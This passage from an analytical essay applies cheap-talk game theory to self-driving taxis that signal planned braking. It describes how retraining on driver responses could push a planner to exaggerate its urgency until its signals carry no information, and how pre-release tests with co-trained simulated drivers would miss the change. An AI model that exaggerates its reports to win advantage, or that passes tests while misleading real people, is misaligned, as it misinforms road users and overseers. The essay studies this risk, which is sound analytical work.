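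People can learn an arbitrary code, but not always quickly. In a game described in Blume, Lai and Lim's 2017 survey of cheap-talk experiments, players who had the same aims and could see a history of how others had played began with meaningless symbols and were communicating perfectly by the twentieth round. In experiments by Bruner and colleagues, where players saw only their own results and had to distinguish three facts, full communication emerged in three of ten sessions. Pedestrians are closer to the second group, since they rarely see a record of what a self-driving taxi's light meant to other people.

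Engineers could instead train a planner to report truthfully by scoring its report of planned braking only on how well it matched the braking that followed. Another driver's response would not affect the score, so the planner would gain nothing by exaggerating, and its reports could be as precise as its predictions. Crawford and Sobel's 1982 limit on precision would not apply because the planner would not be choosing messages to influence the driver.

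The eight-model test is weaker evidence about such a planner because the prompts gave each language model its bias as a number, which it could add to the truth. A driving system's reward contains no such number, and its preference for extra room may be the unintended result of several terms. The test is more relevant to a vehicle that uses a language model to write its announcements, but that model would be describing a street without being given a payoff formula.

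No sender in these experiments controlled a vehicle. The receivers were tables of estimates, exact formulas, statistical procedures or other language models, and no experiment required a receiver to judge a gap in traffic while watching a signal lamp.

### How further training could remove the information

Suppose a company launches a taxi that reports its urgency plus a bias of 0.04, and drivers learn to subtract the 0.04. The company then retrains the system on data from the road, rewarding it for getting the amount of room it prefers. A taxi with a true urgency of 0.30, which used to report 0.34, now does better by reporting 0.38. Once drivers learn to subtract 0.08, the next round of training favours 0.42.

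The exaggeration alone would not destroy the information, since drivers could subtract more as the taxis exaggerated more. But the scale has a maximum, so the most urgent taxis would soon have to send the same messages as each other. In the learning process that Gordon and colleagues studied, play ended in a partition equilibrium wherever it began. The cycles that Calvano and colleagues found show that other learning rules can preserve more information if receivers keep up with the senders' changing messages, but drivers who meet the taxi once a week probably wouldn't keep up.

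Retraining can select for exaggeration even without reinforcement learning. This would happen if a company tested several versions of a display and kept whichever got its taxis the most room, though its engineers might describe that version as the clearest.

A penalty for inaccurate reports would slow this down. An objective that penalizes inaccuracy and rewards the driver's response has the same form as Kartik's model of lying costs. In that model, a strongly biased sender's messages convey nothing when the weight on accuracy is too low. A company could therefore make the taxi's messages uninformative by increasing the weight on traffic flow, without deciding to change what the taxi reports.

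Tests run before an update would not reveal the change. An engineer would have to compare the new version's messages with the facts, then check how real drivers respond to them. The system could keep scoring well with simulated drivers trained alongside it because they had learned the new code, while people on the road were still subtracting 2 metres.
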